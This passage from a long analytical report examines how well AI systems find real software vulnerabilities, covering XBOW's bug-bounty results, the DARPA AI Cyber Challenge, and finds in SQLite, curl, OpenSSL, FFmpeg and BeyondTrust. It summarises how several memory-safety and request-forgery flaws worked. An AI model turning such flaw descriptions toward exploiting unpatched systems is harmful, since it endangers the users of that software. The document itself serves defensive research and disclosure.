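In the same post, XBOW wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue. This contradicts its own figures, which show that owners judged 209 reports merely informative. XBOW explained that many of those came from programmes that exclude certain kinds of flaw, or flaws in other companies' software. Owners decide whether such a flaw matters, even if an automatic checker can confirm that it exists.

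XBOW says owners classified its submissions from the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These total 885, about twice the number of reports that owners had accepted. Even if every undecided report was valid, at least 278 of the 885 must have been duplicates, informative or not applicable, so the 54 cannot be read as a count of confirmed critical flaws.

### Where people came in

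XBOW's description of the product as needing no human input is roughly true of the attack itself, but people built the validators and the scoring system, corrected the list of targets and stepped in when a task took too many attempts.

XBOW's security team also reviewed every report before submitting it. HackerOne's rules for hackbots, which Prins announced in February 2025, required human experts to investigate and confirm each potential flaw before submission. XBOW hasn't published how many reports its reviewers held back, so the 49% describes the system and its reviewers together.

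XBOW also had an interest in the publicity. It announced the ranking on 24 June 2025, the same day as a $75 million investment. De Moor told CyberScoop that the bounties had not yet covered the cost of running the system, so the leaderboard was worth more to XBOW as a test and an advertisement than as a source of income. When the company raised another $120 million in March 2026, de Moor again cited its first place, according to FinTech Global's *XBOW raises $120m Series C to scale autonomous hacker*.

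### Results that outsiders cannot check

An owner's decision to accept a report is strong evidence that the vulnerability is real, because an organisation that may have to pay for a report has little reason to accept a false one. But the reports usually stay private, so outsiders mostly see only the resulting points.

Most flaws in live websites also get no CVE number. A CVE record mainly helps people who run their own copy of a program find out whether they need to update it. A website runs on its owner's servers, so once the owner fixes a flaw, visitors have nothing to install. The fix also replaces the faulty version, so nobody outside the company can test it again, whereas anyone can still build the faulty version of SQLite and repeat Google's test.

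XBOW found a cross-site scripting flaw in Palo Alto Networks' GlobalProtect, a product that customers install to give employees remote access to a company network. XBOW said the flaw affected more than 2,000 machines. In *CVE-2025-0133*, Palo Alto Networks thanked XBOW for reporting it and told customers how to block attacks. XBOW presented the flaw as one of its most interesting and impactful finds, but Palo Alto Networks rated it 2 out of 10, or Low.

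Flaws in live services occasionally get CVE numbers. *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW* (Waisman, 2026) reports that Microsoft credited XBOW with CVE-2026-21536, a flaw in Microsoft's Devices Pricing Program. RCE is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. The record at GCVE (2026) marks the program as an exclusively hosted service, attributes the flaw to unrestricted uploading of dangerous files, and lists no affected version. It confirms that Microsoft accepted the flaw but lacks the detail needed to reproduce it.

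HackerOne has since tightened its publicity rules. Its *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) bar a company that hunts for bounties from naming a customer, or publicising its part in a programme, without that customer's written approval. The company also needs permission to use HackerOne's name in marketing or messages to investors.

### Volume or impact?

Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. Amélie Koran, who has worked in security for Walmart and the US government, called XBOW's findings "surface material". Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said that such systems tend to find flaws that are easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. This follows from XBOW's design, which depends on its validators.

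De Moor disagreed and said XBOW would publish more complex examples. The technical posts on its blog that summer included a flaw in Akamai's CloudTest involving XML, a format for exchanging data, and a cross-site scripting flaw in Salesforce. Both types were on Koran's list of basic finds, although a common type of flaw can still be hard to reach.

The scores partly support the critics. CyberScoop gave XBOW's score as about 17 out of 50, evidently for Impact, a HackerOne measure. HackerOne awards at least 25 points for a bounty above a programme's average and at least 10 for any other. If those values applied in 2025, a mean of 17 implies that at most about half of XBOW's bounties were above average. Programme owners still rated a third of its recent reports high or critical. The two figures are compatible because a dangerous type of flaw on an unimportant server may earn a small bounty,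 and Impact excludes programmes that pay nothing.

### Separate rankings, and the field in 2026

Some competitors objected to comparing a company with individuals. HackerOne responded in the summer of 2025 by ranking individuals and collectives separately, as its *Hacking in the Age of AI* explains. Prins told CyberScoop that many individuals also use AI, but that XBOW had several employees and outside investment behind it. Since May 2026, HackerOne has also required companies to use labelled accounts. Some programmes have become stricter about whose reports they accept. Node.js, for example, now requires a minimum Signal score.

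XBOW stopped competing for rank in August 2025 and turned to selling pre-release software tests. The 2026 investment valued the company at more than a billion dollars, according to XBOW (2026). XBOW's product is also in public preview inside Microsoft Security Copilot, the assistant used in the bootloader case.

Others have taken XBOW's place on the leaderboards. In *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026), FireCompass claims third place on the US list for businesses. From April to June 2026, the company submitted 150 reports, of which owners accepted 19 and closed 58 as duplicates. At $5,000 a month, each accepted report cost about $790. Counting every submission, FireCompass had an acceptance rate of 13%, compared with 41% for XBOW, and its share of duplicates was about twice as high. Since 19 accepted reports were enough for third place, the separate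 business ranking seems much easier to climb than the one XBOW topped. HackerOne has not verified the company's account.

A test on open-source software allows a more direct comparison because anyone can inspect the code. The security firm Doyensec ran such a test on XBOW and a competitor, Aikido, which paid for it. Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron, another competitor, then ran his company's product on one of the same applications, a feedback tool called Fider, and published the results in *Hacktron vs. XBOW and Aikido*.

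| System | Price in dollars | Time | Flaws reported | Confirmed as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | 4,000 | About a week | 25 | 24 |
| Aikido | 4,000 | About 8 hours 40 minutes | 19 | 17 |
| Hacktron | 350 | 27 minutes | 31 | 27 |

XBOW was the slowest but had the fewest false positives. Its severity ratings matched the reviewers' in 71% of cases, compared with 76% for Aikido and 22% for Hacktron. Pedhapati checked Hacktron's findings himself, so the figure of 27 is not based on outside review, unlike the results for the other two products.

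## Real flaws found by the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge systems

XBOW's record shows how many of its reports were accepted by owners, but nobody knows how many flaws its system missed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, could measure this in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, because the organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects. Teams built automatic systems to find and patch them.

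DARPA ran a similar contest from 2014 to 2016, but with simplified programs in a controlled setting, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning team's system. AIxCC used real C and Java software and encouraged teams to use language models. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that teams could not touch their systems after deploying them, so a single crash could end a team's run.

### How the scoring worked

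*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final, based on the competition's database and the teams' code. About half of the researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the competition. Others came from two rival teams and from Kudu Dynamics, which organised it.

A system could earn points in four ways:

- 1 to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the program crash or misbehave.
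- 3 to 6 points for a patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working.
- 0.5 to 1 point for judging correctly whether a static analysis warning described a real flaw.
- Up to 7 points for grouping the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw. A wrong grouping could cost up to 7.

Late submissions earned as little as half the points. The organisers also reduced a team's score on each task according to r, the share of its submissions that were correct. The published reductions, 6% when r is 50% and 13% when r is 40%, fit the formula (1 − r)⁴. A system that was wrong half the time lost very little, although its reports would have wasted a lot of a maintainer's time.

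### What planted flaws can measure

Because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, they could calculate the share that each system found. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team of the same name, Fuzzing Brain for short, found 28 flaws in the final, six of them previously unknown. The other 22 were 35% of the 63 planted flaws. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for the previously unknown flaws, because nobody knows how many the projects contain.

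Success on planted flaws predicts success on real ones only if the two kinds are alike. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on past flaws rather than reusing them, because a language model might have seen the originals in its training data. Some were crude, and *AIxCC curl details* (2025), by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes several flaws in handlers for invented protocols, including a "maybe not so sneaky" null-pointer dereference. Other planted flaws were backdoors that a patch could simply delete.

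In 32 of the final's 48 scored tasks, the search was also narrower because the system received a code change to examine, as in Big Sleep's variant analysis. The changes that contained a planted flaw were 163 to 1,407 lines long. Someone looking for an unknown flaw in an old project has no such change to start from.

### The 2024 semifinal and a crash in SQLite

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal, which ended in August 2024. Their systems searched for flaws in Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite and Apache Tika, according to a message in the mailing-list archive at Openwall (2024). Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* explains that each system had four hours per project, three moderately powerful computers and $100 in language-model credits. Together the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), according to the award slides by DARPA's programme manager,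 Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

During the semifinal, the competing systems also found one real flaw. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes how the team's system, Atlantis, found a bug in SQLite's full-text search module. The part of the module that splits text into groups of three characters takes its settings as a list of alternating names and values. If the last name had no value, the code failed to notice and read one place past the end of the list. SQLite had reserved spare memory there and filled it with zeros, so the program tried to use zero as an address and crashed.

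The organisers reported the SQLite bug in *Crash in FTS5 Module* (AIxCC Reporting, 2024), and SQLite's developers committed a fix the same day. Atlantis had also written a patch, which took about 15 minutes to build, refine and test. Its patch made the function return an error if the value was missing, while SQLite's final fix rejects any list with an odd number of items. Two similar functions in the same file already checked that the number of items was even.

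Team Atlanta conceded that human researchers might consider the bug trivial. It earned the team no points because the semifinal rewarded only planted flaws, but it prompted the Big Sleep team to choose SQLite as its target. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, combined language-model agents with conventional program analysis, and the team does not specify which produced the crashing input.

### The 2025 final

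Each of the seven finalist teams received $2 million. Their systems then ran for about 143 hours, with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits per team. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced the results on 8 August. The systems analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws, which gave a discovery rate of 77%, and later corrected the total.

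The 86% is the combined result of all seven systems. The table gives each team's results, with the numbers of flaws and accepted patches calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report. The flaw counts include both real and planted flaws.

| Team | Final score | Spending on computing and models | Flaws proved | Patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 43 | 31 of 37 |
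| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 28 | 19 of 24 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 34 | 20 of 63 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 28 | 14 of 60 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 28 | 11 of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 41 | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 1 | 1 of 3 |

Team Atlanta, the winner, proved 43 flaws. Every team found at least one real flaw, so at most 42 of these were among the 63 planted ones (67%). 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws but came sixth, mainly because a bug in its submission code lost it most of its points for patches.

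The rise from 37% in the semifinal to 86% in the final does not measure how much the systems improved, because the final used different flaws, much larger budgets, and projects already set up for OSS-Fuzz.

DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task and contrasted it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. On Carney's slides, a "task" means any successful proof, patch, warning assessment or grouping. At $152 each, the total spending of $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successes. But the accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues imply only about 430 distinct successes, which would cost about $830 each. Repeated submissions may explain much of the gap, since Lacrosse's system sent more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw.

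The teams spent even more per planted flaw found, about $6,600. That figure includes spending by seven teams searching the same code, so one team working alone would probably have spent less per flaw.

### How much a plain fuzzer would have found

Zhang and colleagues also ran a conventional fuzzer on the planted flaws, a comparison missing from most accounts of AI finds. They gave it 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each fuzz target that could reach a flaw, and repeated the test three times. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, and the teams' systems found 22 that it missed.

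| Planted flaws | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the plain fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the teams' systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 23 | 63 |

The systems' advantage was largest in Java. Triggering some Java flaws required a well-formed PDF or spreadsheet, or input in a particular encoding, which random changes rarely produce. A language model can work out the required format from the source code and write a short program that generates a suitable file.

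Fifteen of the 22 extra finds came from tasks that supplied a code change. The two teams that used a conventional method of steering a fuzzer towards changed code found nothing in these tasks that other teams missed, so Zhang and colleagues credit the language models. But they did not test the systems without the models, and they acknowledge that longer fuzzing or better starting inputs might have found more.

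Most of the models the teams used are now old. Carney's slides list GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 among the most used, and Zhang and colleagues write that models have become notably better at security since early 2026.

### Eighteen, 25 or 27 real flaws

In August 2025 DARPA reported that the teams' systems had also found 18 real flaws during the final, six in C code and 12 in Java. One of the C flaws was in the Linux system software systemd, whose maintainers had independently found and fixed it. The teams supplied patches for 11 of the real flaws, all of them in Java. According to Carney, they wrote three of those patches without an input that triggered the flaw.

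Later counts are higher than DARPA's. Zhang and colleagues report 25 distinct flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste, of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which helped handle the reports, writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 issues. None of these sources explains the differences, although DARPA published its figure before the checking was complete. Neither later count is broken down by programming language.

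Some of the 27 turned out not to be security flaws. Apache POI, a Java library for reading Office files, warns users to expect any kind of exception (Java's way of signalling an error) when processing documents, so reports that a file could cause one did not count as security flaws.

Zhang and colleagues leave out details of the real flaws found in the final because disclosure was still under way. The practice rounds are better documented.

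### Two memory errors in SQLite's zip code

In one practice round, the organisers gave the teams SQLite with a fuzz target that ran arbitrary database commands. Theori's system found the planted flaws and many other ways to crash the program, at least two of which mattered for security, according to Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025). Those two were in the extension that lets SQLite read and write zip files.

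The first was an out-of-bounds write. The extension builds each zip entry's header in a 65,656-byte block, and the crash log shows the code writing past the end of it. The second was an out-of-bounds read when loading a corrupted zip file. Triggering it required both a valid database command and a carefully constructed zip file, which a fuzzer is unlikely to produce together by chance.

No fuzzer took part in either find. The system worked in stages:

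1. Language models read the code and wrote many brief reports of possible bugs.
2. A cheap classifier scored each report. One such check, on a different project, cost $0.004.
3. An agent that could search the source code checked the promising reports and added details.
4. Three agents raced to write an input that would trigger the bug, and AddressSanitizer confirmed the crash.

The system also wrote a patch for the out-of-bounds write before it had an input that triggered the bug. Later testing with such an input showed that the patch was incomplete, and the system tried again.

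SQLite's developers fixed both flaws on 5 August 2025. According to the crash log, the first was in the source code of SQLite's command-line program, outside the core library, as was the flaw Big Sleep found in 2024. The developers' usual objection, that an attacker must be able to run arbitrary SQL, applies here too.

Theori says nobody helped the system select or rank the reports. People did choose which results to publish, from more than 100 gigabytes of logs.

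### An integer overflow in FreeRDP

In another practice round, Theori's system received a warning from the static analysis tool Infer about a possible integer overflow in FreeRDP, a free program for controlling a computer remotely. The code that reads information about a client's monitors subtracts one 32-bit number from another, and Infer could not rule out a result too large or too small to store.

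The warning gave little more than a line number. A language-model agent had to work out which fuzz target could reach the code and how to build a message that FreeRDP would accept. When its first attempts failed, a second agent with a debugger reported that FreeRDP was rejecting the message because an identifier was wrongly encoded. The first agent succeeded after about 40 minutes and $4.25 of model use.

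Theori had run a conventional fuzzer on FreeRDP for many hours on many cores and never triggered the overflow. But the low cost is for one successful run. The system noticed the bug in several test runs but rarely triggered it. In tests on Apache Tika, the attempts to trigger reported bugs, including false reports, cost hundreds of dollars in total.

This FreeRDP bug was not a zero-day, because the developers had already fixed it. It was still a fair test of the system, because the organisers did not know of the bug, and the fix came after they copied the code and after the model's training data ended. Of the two practice-round cases, the SQLite flaws are better evidence that language models can find bugs by reading code, because in FreeRDP a conventional tool pointed to the line.

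### The work before the run

Nobody could intervene during the 143 hours, but the teams had spent two years preparing. A member of 42-b3yond-6ug writes in *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025) that the team "pretty much abandoned" coursework and research projects to focus on the competition. Shellphish's system had 53 components. Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams, had a language model write more than 90% of its code, but its members designed the 23 search strategies.

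The organisers also gave each scored project a working build and at least one fuzz target, 301 targets in all. Five other tasks had no fuzz targets, and the organisers did not score them. Five of the teams collected starting inputs for their fuzzers beforehand, mostly from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz and GitHub. Three unscored rounds gave everyone a chance to find mistakes.

Reliability probably affected the ranking more than skill at finding flaws. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, and this probably stopped the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori partway through the final. Team Atlanta's system skipped patches for any file with "fuzz" in its path, to avoid changing the fuzz targets. Hours before the deadline, the team discovered that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project, so the system would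 have patched nothing.

The $152 per task does not include this work. The competition's prize money alone was $30.5 million, about 85 times the cost of running the systems in the final.

### Disclosure and later finds

After the final, OSTIF hired Ada Logics, a company experienced in fuzzing, to reproduce each candidate flaw before anyone contacted the maintainers. Kudu Dynamics and OSTIF then coordinated private reports, usually with a 90-day disclosure deadline. Some reports included the systems' patches.

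Checking took so long that some projects fixed the flaws before it was finished. Woeste suspects that the teams had already sent the projects their new fuzz targets, which then found the same bugs again. In one case OSS-Fuzz had found the bug before the competition, but the project had not fixed it. Woeste advises that such systems check a project's documentation for what it accepts as a security flaw before reporting anything.

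All seven teams have released their systems, which anyone can download from the AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* along with the tasks and the scoring software. The systems are harder to run because they were built for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, which Zhang and colleagues see as a barrier for small projects. Georgia Tech researchers, including members of Team Atlanta, created a framework called OSS-CRS to make such systems easier to use on open-source software. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now hosts it.

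Woeste lists these finds from after the competition:

- Fuzzing Brain's system found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, including the printing software CUPS. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36.
- Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 in 16 projects, including PHP and U-Boot. Nine had fixes, and maintainers had confirmed another eight.
- 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other programs.

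The first two teams' confirmation rates are 69% and 68%. These could rise, because unconfirmed reports may still be waiting for an answer. Fuzzing Brain's own update, covered earlier, gives a larger total, so the two tallies probably come from different dates.

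## Independent researchers, startups and a novice

The AIxCC teams spent two years preparing their systems, but by the autumn of 2025 anyone could upload source code to a commercial AI scanner and receive a list of suspected bugs about an hour later. A security engineer with 15 years' experience, several startups and a reporter with no coding experience have all reported real flaws found with the help of such scanners or ordinary chatbots.

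### Joshua Rogers and curl

Joshua Rogers, an Australian engineer who had worked for the browser company Opera, was testing AI code reviewers for his employer, a cryptocurrency firm. He told Bressers (2025) on a podcast that he used free trials and also ran the products on open-source programs. His favourite, ZeroPath, found about 98% of the curl bugs from this testing, according to Rogers's *Retrospective*.

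Rogers's *Hacking with AI SASTs* describes how he thinks these scanners work, although he could not see inside them. SAST stands for static application security testing, another name for static analysis.

1. The scanner indexes the code and tries to establish what the program is for.
2. It picks places to examine, either with conventional pattern-matching tools on very loose settings or by going through the code one function or file at a time.
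3. A language model follows up each suspicious place by reading related functions and looking for safeguards elsewhere.
4. A final stage removes false positives and duplicates and assigns severity ratings.

Rogers found the last stage unreliable. Scanners rated some trivial problems critical, such as a read one byte past the end of a buffer, and some critical ones low. Nearly all the results from one product, Amplify, were false positives. The bugs reported also changed from run to run, so a single scan was never a full audit.

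His first report to curl, in mid-September 2025, described a buffer overflow in the code for Kerberos logins over FTP, an old file-transfer protocol. The report was accurate, but curl's maintainers did not give the bug a CVE number because another bug had already broken that code, so no attacker could reach the overflow. They removed the feature.

At this stage Rogers filtered the results himself. He read each one, asked ChatGPT to explain the descriptions he could not follow, and studied the scanner's proposed patch to understand the reported problem. Sometimes he also asked ChatGPT for a demonstration that the bug was real. He edited every patch before sending it. Some false positives were obvious. For example, a scanner reported that outsiders could make Squid connect to other addresses, but Squid is a proxy server, and its job is to fetch pages on behalf of users.

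After about 15 reports, Stenberg, curl's founder, asked where they were coming from. When Rogers explained, Stenberg asked for the raw results and offered to triage them himself. Curl's maintainers, mainly Stenberg and Stefan Eissing, therefore did most of the filtering, and they knew the code far better than Rogers did.

Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) reports that Rogers's first list held more than 200 suspected issues, and that he followed it with lists of 47 and 158. The maintainers worked through the first list in a couple of days and merged about 50 fixes. They dismissed the other entries because they were false positives, because they were too minor to change, or because the maintainers disagreed with the tool. Rogers reports that, by Stenberg's count, about 20% of ZeroPath's findings in curl were false. If that rate held for the first list, the maintainers dismissed more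 than half of its entries for reasons other than being false.

The number of fixes kept rising. Rogers put it at about 150 in his later post. ZeroPath claimed around 170, but its own breakdown of 20 patches submitted by Rogers and about 130 by the maintainers adds up to about 150.

Very few of these bugs were vulnerabilities. Stenberg first thought the list might contain "one or two actual security flaws", according to Willison's *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*. None of the first 50 was critical, according to *AI slop?*, an article in the Swedish electronics journal Elektroniktidningen. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that by May 2026, scans with ZeroPath, OpenAI's Codex Security and a tool from the startup AISLE had together led to 200 to 300 fixes and "probably a dozen or more" CVEs. Twelve CVEs would be 4% to 6% of the fixes. Stenberg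 does not give Rogers's share separately.

Even so, the results surprised Stenberg, because the curl project already ran six conventional tools, including CodeQL and OSS-Fuzz, and fixed everything they reported. He thinks the new scanners found more mainly because they read all the source code without building the program. Older analysers need a working build, and curl has so many possible build configurations that some of its code had hardly ever gone through an analyser.

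Better coverage does not explain all of these finds. In TFTP, another file-transfer protocol, a client must keep using the port from which the server first replied. curl accepted packets from any port or address, so another machine on the network could have inserted its own data into a download. The code looks correct to a reader who doesn't know the protocol's rules. Other bugs came to light because the code did not do what the comment above it described.

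Stenberg called the new scanners "more evolution than revolution" and noted that curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release. The scanners also miss vulnerabilities. Rogers and a friend saw some when they read an old program written in 1990s-style C, but the scanner reported none.

Rogers's experience suggests that finding suspected bugs now takes much less skill than judging them. He could find hundreds in software he had not written, but he told Bressers that he sometimes understood every word of a report but not what it meant. A maintainer could settle such cases quickly. Someone without Rogers's background would have had trouble writing the first 15 reports well enough to make Stenberg want more.

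### AISLE and OpenSSL

Rogers later joined AISLE, a startup that sells a system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. In 2026, curl credited "Joshua Rogers (Aisle Research)" with finding a flaw that could expose login details. AISLE began analysing OpenSSL in August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*.

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL published 12 CVEs in one release and credited researchers at AISLE with reporting all of them. OpenSSL's developers rated one High, one Moderate and ten Low.

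| Where the flaws were | Flaws | OpenSSL's rating | What limited or increased the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading encrypted messages in the CMS format, used for secure email | 1 | High | The overflow happens before any check of the message, so an attacker needs no key |
| Reading PKCS#12 files, which usually store private keys | 4 | 1 Moderate, 3 Low | An attacker has to get a program to open a malicious file |
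| Receiving compressed certificates in TLS, the protocol that secures websites | 1 | Low | An attacker can waste about 22 MB of memory per connection but cannot corrupt it |
| Other functions and a command-line tool | 6 | Low | Few programs use the code in the way that exposes the flaw |

The High-severity flaw, CVE-2025-15467, involves the initialization vector, a value that accompanies an encrypted message and makes each encryption different. OpenSSL copied it into a fixed-size space on the stack without checking that it would fit. An oversized value could crash the program and might let an attacker run code, depending on the system's protections.

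Some of the Low-severity flaws AISLE found were not memory errors. With certain signature algorithms, OpenSSL's command for signing files read only the first 16 MB and reported success. Someone could then alter the rest of a larger file, and the same command would still accept the signature. This causes no crash, so AddressSanitizer would not detect it.

AISLE reported all 12 flaws fixed in the OpenSSL release, sending in its reports between September and January. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the firm's count of 15 flaws in total, including three from an earlier release, and 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs numbered in 2025. AISLE's share of the release is less informative than the flaws' ratings, because it depends on who else was reporting flaws at the time and on how OpenSSL grouped them.

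At least one of the flaws was reported twice, independently. AISLE reported the Moderate flaw on 11 September 2025, and Hamza, a researcher from Metadust, reported it on 14 October. OpenSSL does not mention how Hamza found it, so the case is not evidence that finding the flaw required AI.

On its blog, AISLE attributes all 12 flaws to an "autonomous analyzer". According to its press release, carried by AI Magazine as *AISLE Researchers Identify 12 New Security Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL Using AI-Driven Discovery*, the AI discovered the flaws and AISLE's research team validated them. The advisory names four AISLE researchers as reporters. AISLE staff also wrote four of the fixes alone and helped with a fifth. Writing patches that OpenSSL accepts takes considerable expertise, so the case is weak evidence of what less skilled users would achieve with the analyser.

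An advisory lists only the flaws a project accepts, so it does not show how many reports OpenSSL rejected, how many candidates AISLE's reviewers discarded beforehand, or what the search cost.

### depthfirst's 21 flaws for $1,000

The security startup depthfirst says in *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* that its agent found 21 previously unknown flaws in the video software FFmpeg for a total of roughly $1,000. The company says this was a tenth of what Anthropic had spent searching the same code with its Mythos model. Google's Big Sleep team had also reported 13 flaws in FFmpeg.

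The depthfirst agent starts by mapping the places where outside data enters the program. Copies of the agent then work in parallel to trace that data through the code and test suspected flaws. For each confirmed flaw, the system produces an input that triggers it.

One of the flaws is in FFmpeg's code for receiving AV1 video over a network. The code is supposed to skip a certain kind of marker in the stream. When it did so, it moved its writing position forward without reserving memory for the skipped part, so it wrote the next piece of video past the end of the buffer. To trigger the flaw, a user only had to open a stream from an attacker's server.

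The $1,000 total works out to about $48 for each of the 21 flaws. But depthfirst doesn't break down the total or specify whether it covers failed runs, the computers that tested the inputs, or the time its staff spent checking results and writing reports. The total presumably excludes the cost of developing the agent. It is probably what the company paid to run a finished product, and a newcomer could not repeat the search for that amount.

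The comparison with Anthropic has the same weakness, since neither sum comes with a breakdown and the two searches found different flaws. depthfirst also wanted to see whether its agent could rediscover the flaws that Google and Anthropic had found, but it reports only the new ones. The number of known flaws the agent missed would have been a better measure of its skill than the price.

It also does not report how many suspected flaws failed the agent's tests. Requiring a working input should keep false positives low among the 21, but it does not show how much of the $1,000 was spent on mistaken ideas.

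The company writes that eight of the flaws had received CVE numbers, although it lists nine. It says FFmpeg has fixed the other 12. This is fairly good evidence that the flaws are real, but they vary a lot, and the list gives no severity ratings. The company labels most of the 12 without CVE numbers as overflows, yet by its own descriptions at least six are only improper reads.

One of the vulnerabilities dates from 2003 and went undetected through 23 years of testing. Four entered the code in 2025, so earlier fuzzing could not have caught them.

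### Hacktron and a flaw in BeyondTrust

The startup Hacktron found its best-known flaw, CVE-2026-1731, in BeyondTrust's Remote Support, a commercial product that lets technicians control other people's computers. The flaw allowed anyone who could reach a vulnerable server to run commands on it without logging in. According to Rapid7, a security company, it scored 9.9 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale and also affected older versions of a second product, Privileged Remote Access.

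Hacktron's system identified the BeyondTrust flaw on 31 January 2026, according to Intel 471. BeyondTrust repaired the servers it runs for customers on 2 February and published its advisory on 6 February. Customers with their own servers had to install the update themselves, and attackers were exploiting the flaw within about a week, according to The Stack's *Exploitation of critical BeyondTrust bug now underway*.

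The AI's role is less certain. In *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust*, the company's account, Jaiswal and Pedhapati write that Hacktron's agents found the flaw by variant analysis during automatic scans of business software. The Stack reports that Harsh Jaiswal, Hacktron's founder, spotted the bug and credited AI with the proof of concept. ThaiCERT's *BeyondTrust Fixes Pre-Authentication Vulnerability Allowing Remote Code Execution* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, names both Jaiswal and the Hacktron AI team.

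Patch Day Alert's *BeyondTrust RS/PRA hit again*, on an anonymous website, adds that Jaiswal started from a flaw BeyondTrust had fixed in December 2024 and asked whether the same mistake existed elsewhere. The program reportedly took a version number from the other computer and passed it to a script without checking that it was a number. If the account is right, a person supplied the idea that shortened the search, much as Google's staff did for Big Sleep in 2025. Knowing which old fix to start from is a skill, and an agent that scans many products could also apply it at scale.

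Hacktron's find has no cost figure, and the number of attempts would be hard to define. The flaw came out of scans across many products, so a fair count would include every product in which the agents found nothing, but the CVE record covers only the successful find.

### A reporter's first vulnerability

Greg Otto, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop, had no coding experience when he decided to look for a software flaw. He had heard Michael Aiello, an OpenAI executive, talk about maintainers overwhelmed by AI-generated bug reports, and concluded that finding bugs must have become easy. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how he found, tested and reported a vulnerability in six hours with two free language models.

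One of the models, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, helped Otto choose a target. He didn't want a neglected program that nobody used, and he ruled out Linux because thousands of researchers already study it. He settled on plugins for WordPress, the website-building software, because they account for more than 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities. Gemini suggested plugins that handle files. Otto picked WPIDE, which lets administrators edit and run code from a website's control panel and has more than 40,000 active installations.

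Following Gemini's instructions, Otto installed the plugin, opened its code in an editor and searched for a label that marks functions a browser can call. He did not know what the label meant and followed it like "directions on a map". He then learned from Gemini about nonces, the tokens that WordPress uses to check that a request came from the intended page.

The flaw allowed cross-site request forgery. In this type of attack, a logged-in administrator visits a page controlled by the attacker, and that page makes the administrator's browser send a command to the administrator's own site. The site carries out the command because the administrator is logged in. A site can prevent this by requiring a nonce, a token that the attacker's page does not have.

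Otto submitted the flaw to a third party and linked to the vulnerability database of Patchstack, a WordPress security company. He received confirmation after 24 hours, and the flaw became CVE-2026-124251. CyberScoop called it critical in its summary of the article, but Otto doubted that it would have the impact of php2shell, a vulnerability in the PHP programming language that had needed emergency patches.

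The quoted six hours cover only Otto's own work, not the time the third party spent on validation or the time the plugin's developers would need to fix the plugin. He paid nothing for the models.

In Heelan's experiment with o3, an expert chose the code and the model read it. In Otto's case, the model did much of the planning an expert would do, and a beginner carried out its instructions. That supports Otto's view that the barrier to discovery has disappeared for many types of bug. But Otto is not a typical beginner, because he writes about security for a living and knew what a vulnerability report was and where to send one. Reporters who tried and failed would probably not have published articles about it, so his single success cannot show how often a novice would succeed.

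### Why the choice of target matters

Otto's flaw and AISLE's OpenSSL flaws all count as CVEs, but they are evidence of different things. Applying the calculation used for Heelan's repeated runs of o3 to independent reviews of a program shows why.

In a hypothetical example, each review has a 20% chance of spotting an easy flaw and a 1% chance of spotting a hard one.

| Reviews so far | Chance the easy flaw is still there | Chance the hard flaw is still there |
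|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | 33% | 95% |
| 20 | 1% | 82% |

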